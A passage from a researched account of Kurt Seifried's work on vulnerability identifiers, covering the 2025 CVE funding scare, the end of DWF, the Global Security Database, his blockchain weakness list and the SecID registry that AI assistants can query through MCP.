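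Other organisations could not easily have taken over the funding because, as Shostack remembered it, MITRE had difficulty accepting money from anyone but the US government. Some Board members had long worried about this, and a group of them had spent a year planning to move the program to a non-profit. They launched the non-profit, the CVE Foundation (2025), on the day the contract was due to end, arguing that a resource the whole world relies on should not depend on one government.

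Within two days Shostack was tracking three other alternatives: a European Union database, a proposal for a community effort under the security group OWASP, and GCVE. GCVE is the closest to DWF's first design. Each numbering authority includes its own number in every identifier it issues, so no two can issue the same identifier and none has to request a block of numbers. Existing CVE numbers convert to GCVE identifiers with the authority number 0, much as they once converted to DWF numbers.

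A system like this can keep issuing numbers if any one member loses its funding, an assurance CVE lacked in April 2025. But Shostack thought issuing numbers was the easy part. He argued that CVE's value came from the money and expertise behind a credible program, and from stable names that let people match entries across databases and tools. He wasn't sure who ran GCVE, and said he would add no more anonymous efforts to his list. If authorities name flaws without checking with each other, someone still has to work out which names refer to the same flaw.

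CISA made a similar point in September 2025, when its representative told the CVE Board that the agency was firmly committed to funding the program and that a fragmented system would serve the community badly. CISA had an interest in saying so, but people who have to match several identifiers for one flaw would probably agree. The program continued after the 11-month extension ended, and in May 2026 MITRE was introducing a new version of its request form.

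The scare supports Seifried's 2016 warning against relying on "a single entity or organization", although he based that warning on unanswered email rather than an expiring contract. It is weaker support for the DWF of 2021, which depended on a handful of volunteers and would have been no safer as a replacement.

### The end of DWF

By then, DWF had been gone for almost four years. In July 2021, four months after the relaunch, Open Source Security announced that the project was dissolving immediately and directed its supporters to a new working group at the CSA. Open Source Security conceded that DWF had not grown to "an enormous size" and described it as a way of finding out which ideas worked.

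DWF met the Board's April request for a renaming by changing the prefix of all its identifiers from CVE to UVI, the name of the CSA's successor project. It also transferred the domain iwantacve.org to MITRE and said it hoped MITRE would keep running a service there that made getting a CVE number "quick and painless".

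## Work at the Cloud Security Alliance, from IT and blockchain to AI

Seifried had been Director of IT at the CSA, DWF's new home, since at least 2017, at first alongside his job at Red Hat. He knew the CSA's chief executive, Jim Reavis, from SecurityPortal.

His later job titles are hard to date exactly. He was Chief Blockchain Officer by March 2019 and director of special projects by March 2022, but an SC Magazine podcast biography lists both titles together. His GitHub profile still mentioned special projects in April 2024, and he was Chief Innovation Officer by April 2026. That title also appears on a post he wrote in 2020, so the bylines on his older articles do not reliably show the job he had at the time.

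### Cloud services without CVE numbers

In August 2018, Seifried and Victor Chin, a CSA research analyst, described a gap in the CVE program in *CVE and Cloud Services, Part 1*. Under one of the program's rules, INC3, a flaw should get a CVE number only if it was in something the customer controlled or could install. Customer database software that a company ran on its own server met this condition. If the company rented a similar program as an online service, the provider controlled it, and a flaw in it would generally get no number.

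Seifried and Chin argued that without a CVE number, customers also lost the details normally attached to one, such as workarounds and affected versions. Customers may still need to know whether a flaw exposed their data, even though a cloud provider usually fixes it for everyone at once and leaves them nothing to install. The CSA and the CVE Board were considering a change to the rule, and Seifried and Chin asked readers of the post for their opinions.

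### Blockchain

A blockchain is a record that many computers keep together without a central owner. The CSA's entry for Seifried's *Blockchain Demo*, dated 5 March 2019, gives his name and title but does not describe what he demonstrated.

Seifried presented a list of blockchain weaknesses in *Over 200 Documented Blockchain Attacks, Vulnerabilities and Weaknesses* (2020). A weakness is a type of mistake, unlike the individual flaws that CVE numbers identify. Many security scanners base their checks on the main public list of weaknesses, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). Seifried thought a scanner would probably catch common mistakes in a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, but could miss mistakes specific to blockchains. He also thought developers would have trouble finding and fixing a type of mistake that had no name.

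The CSA's list had almost 200 entries according to the post's text, but over 200 according to its title. About half were in no other public database. One was the 51% attack, in which someone who gains most of a network's computing power can disrupt it. Another covered networks with so little total computing power that an attacker could rent enough to do this. Seifried called the list rough, and some entries were barely definitions. The entry for "API Exposure" contained only the statement that an attacker can attack an improperly exposed API, the interface through which programs communicate.

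He gave companies more practical advice in TechTarget's *8 blockchain security risks to weigh before adoption*, which first appeared in about May 2021. He complained that CVE hardly covered blockchain software, and that flaws without official recognition "don't exist for many large organizations". He also described a break-in at Paid Network that no list of coding mistakes would have prevented. The company had hired a developer to write a smart contract, which passed a security audit, but the company never replaced the developer's secret key. The key later turned up in a public code repository, and an attacker used it to drain the contract.

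Seifried hoped that CWE would adopt the CSA's entries so that scanners would start checking for them. According to the updated TechTarget article, CWE still does not cover blockchain specifically, so it had apparently not adopted them. The list contributed to a paper on the ten most important blockchain attacks, which the Cloud Security Alliance (2021) released that September.

### The Global Security Database

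DWF's data had moved to the CSA's successor project, the Universal Vulnerability Identifier (UVI), by 30 June 2021, two weeks before DWF announced that it was dissolving. The date comes from a mailing list for OSV, a database of open source flaws that had imported DWF's entries. In *Regarding the new CVE prefix* (2021), Tom Levy asked whether these new entries were reserved CVE numbers or were unrelated to CVE. He learned three weeks later that they were DWF's and that their identifiers now started with UVI. The CVE Board had complained about the same confusion in April.

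The UVI name didn't last long. Open Source Security still used it on 15 July, but the CSA's announcement of the same date, *Got Vulnerability?* (2021), calls the group the Global Security Database (GSD) Working Group. The CSA argued that the number of connected computers had grown by several orders of magnitude since Windows 95, but the number of reported flaws had not kept pace. It wanted identifiers "on demand" for software, online services and other infrastructure, which would include the cloud services that INC3 left out.

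GSD identifiers consisted of the prefix GSD, a year and a number, so nobody could mistake one for an official CVE number, as Levy had done with DWF's. According to the project's to-do list, *GSD database*, numbers below one million were for data copied from CVE, so GSD-2021-44228 matched CVE-2021-44228. The project copied CVE's data mainly because outsiders could not easily update the originals. Each GSD file could hold the CVE record next to GSD's own information, and anyone could propose a change. This partly addressed Maier's 2017 complaint that outsiders could no longer add to CVE requests.

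People could request an identifier through a web form, and programs could fetch the data. The CSA's *gsd-tools* page lists the data under CC0, a licence that lets anyone use it for any purpose. But the data was harder to use because GSD never settled on a format for it. According to the to-do list, the format "only exists in code today", so outside developers had to work it out from the project's software.

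In March 2022 the security company Anchore agreed to contribute the data behind Grype, its free tool for finding known flaws in packaged software. In the press release, *Anchore to Contribute Grype Open Source Vulnerability Data* (2022), Seifried said the data would "jumpstart" a conversation about how the industry finds, reports and tracks flaws. The contribution was useful, but it is weak evidence of outside support for GSD, since Bressers was both Anchore's vice president of security and GSD's other founding member.

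In *Reflections on CVE approach for cloud vulnerabilities*, the security blogger Jericho (2021) had already warned that volunteers burn out and that most public vulnerability databases had closed or gone commercial. His examples included OSVDB and Secunia, the two databases Salo had linked to in his 2012 Mibew request. Jericho thought the worst outcome was a database that disappeared after people had come to depend on it.

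GSD's last recorded update was on 29 April 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Global Security Database*, but that record ends two days later and would not show later changes. The CSA archived the tools on 13 March 2025, making them read-only. Its GitHub page now marks the database as archived too, but gives no reason.

Some of the project's work remained in use after it ended. When the Linux kernel's developers began assigning CVE numbers in early 2024, most of the first few hundred came from older GSD entries. *Open Data* still lists GSD's data among the collections offered by GCVE, the decentralised numbering system.

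### The podcast and AI

Seifried and Bressers also co-hosted the Open Source Security Podcast from 2016. A few of its later episodes were about AI, but the published notes summarise the conversation and rarely show who held which opinion.

In May 2021 they discussed AI-written comments and the difficulty of telling real from fake, but had no real answers, according to the notes. In April 2023 they discussed a fault in ChatGPT that OpenAI had tried to blame on open source software. The two hosts "argue a lot" in that episode, according to the notes from Open Source Security, which don't record who took which side. That July they asked whether AI-generated code was better than a random open source project from GitHub. A Christmas episode about Santa using AI to judge children turned into a more serious discussion of AI making decisions about everyone.

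The episode closest to Seifried's own work, released in late April 2024, covered a paper in which a language model wrote working attacks for flaws that already had CVE numbers. The notes to Open Source Security's *Episode 426* (2024) suggest that professional testers and intelligence services were probably doing this already. According to the notes, people could not keep up with the existing flaws and had no chance of coping with a flood of new ones from language models, so "we really need to rethink how we handle vulnerabilities".

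The podcast ended around the start of 2025. Open Source Security (2025) calls it "a great run" and says both hosts had decided to stop. Bressers kept the website and started interviewing people who work on open source projects, because he felt the world had enough opinions about open source.

Seifried's CSA profile now describes him as having a strong focus on AI security. Most of what he has published about AI under his own name is about making security information easier for AI systems to use, rather than protecting those systems against attack. His main project of this kind is SecID.

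### SecID

The CSA released version 1.0 of SecID on 5 April 2026. In his slides, *SecID* (2026), Seifried calls it "a phone book for security knowledge". A reader can't tell from a CVE number alone where to look it up, since MITRE, the NVD, Red Hat and others may each have a page about the same flaw. SecID gives each of those pages its own label.

The label for MITRE's record of CVE-2024-1234 is `secid:advisory/mitre.org/cve#CVE-2024-1234`. It has five parts:

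- `secid:` shows that the text is a SecID and is the same in every label.
- `advisory` is the type of information, here a notice about a vulnerability. Nine other types cover things like weaknesses, attack techniques and laws.
- `mitre.org` is the domain name of the organisation that publishes the record.
- `cve` is the name of the database.
- `#CVE-2024-1234` is the item in that database, written the way its publisher writes it.

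The format comes from Package URL, a way of naming software packages. Some labels also need a version. For example, item A01 in the OWASP Top 10, a list of common web security risks, referred to different risks in 2017 and 2021. If a user leaves out the year, SecID returns both.

To find Red Hat's page about the same flaw, a user changes the publisher: `secid:advisory/redhat.com/cve#CVE-2024-1234`. The service looks up Red Hat in its registry, checks that the number fits the pattern Red Hat uses, and returns the page's address. The two pages can disagree because Red Hat judges for itself how serious a flaw is for its products. According to the GitHub description of Seifried's *SecID*, the service makes such disagreements easy to find but does not settle them.

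The registry holds patterns and addresses rather than the records themselves, so a successful lookup probably means only that a number has the right form. A mistyped but plausible CVE number could still produce a link.

### How an AI assistant uses SecID

The project's description lists AI agents as SecID's main intended users. An assistant can reach SecID through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. The user adds one web address to the assistant's settings, without a password or a key, and the assistant can then use three tools. Seifried explains them in a second set of slides, *SecID Technical* (2026):

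- `resolve` takes a complete label and returns the address of the record.
- `lookup` takes a type and an identifier and searches every source in the registry.
- `describe` takes part of a label and shows what is available under it.

Suppose an administrator asks an assistant whether Red Hat has fixed CVE-2024-1234. The assistant can call `lookup` with the type "advisory" and the CVE number, without knowing how to write a SecID. SecID returns a list of labels and web addresses. Each result has a weight, which is 100 for MITRE, 80 for the NVD and Red Hat, and 70 for GitHub. The assistant picks Red Hat's address, but it still has to read the page to answer the question.

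SecID also tries to repair bad requests. If an assistant asks for a Red Hat advisory but leaves out the database name, the service fills it in and marks the answer as "corrected". This helps language models, which often get small details of a format wrong, and the label lets the assistant check what the service changed.

Version 1.0 of SecID helps an AI assistant find the right page, but the assistant must still work out what the page means. The claim in the slides that with SecID "every AI assistant becomes security-aware" is therefore too strong for this version.

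Researchers can also use the registry to find out where to report a flaw. It lists 502 partners of the CVE program, with details such as what each one covers, how to contact it and the last CVE number it assigned. An old date on that number may mean that nobody is answering.

### Pointing to identifiers instead of issuing them

DWF and GSD both issued their own numbers, but SecID issues none, so anyone who needs one has to go to an organisation such as MITRE or GitHub. The attitude towards MITRE has also changed. GSD had declared on its website that "no one organization can be responsible for vulnerability data". SecID accepts MITRE's authority over the CVE list, stating in its project description, "If MITRE says something is a CVE, it's a CVE."

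SecID issues no numbers, so it cannot give a flaw a second CVE number or compete with the official list, which were the main objections to DWF. But a researcher whose request a vendor has refused can use SecID only to find someone else to ask, not to get a number. Version 1.0 also does not store connections between records, so it offers no general way to tell that two advisories with different numbers describe the same flaw.

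Seifried's slides from April 2026 give the registry's size as 709 namespaces, and the project's description gives it as 1,151. A namespace is the project's term for a publisher's entry under one type of information, so these totals count an organisation once for every type it appears under. Of the 1,151 namespaces, 486 are places to report flaws, 215 describe organisations and products, and only 56 are sources of advisories.

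The website, the search service and the MCP connection work now. It is less clear whether the ready-made code for developers is available. The slides list Python, TypeScript and Go versions as available, but the project's description still lists them as "in progress". Work had not started on a test suite to check that other people's SecID software behaves correctly.

Version 2.0 is meant to return the information itself. An assistant that looked up CVE-2024-1234 would get the description of the flaw, the type of mistake behind it, the attack techniques that exploit it and the security rules that apply in one answer. To do this, the project would have to record how thousands of entries in different databases relate to each other, which it describes as active research. It would also have to respect each publisher's licence. US government documents are free to copy, but for standards from ISO,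 the international standards body, Seifried plans to keep only the registry entry.
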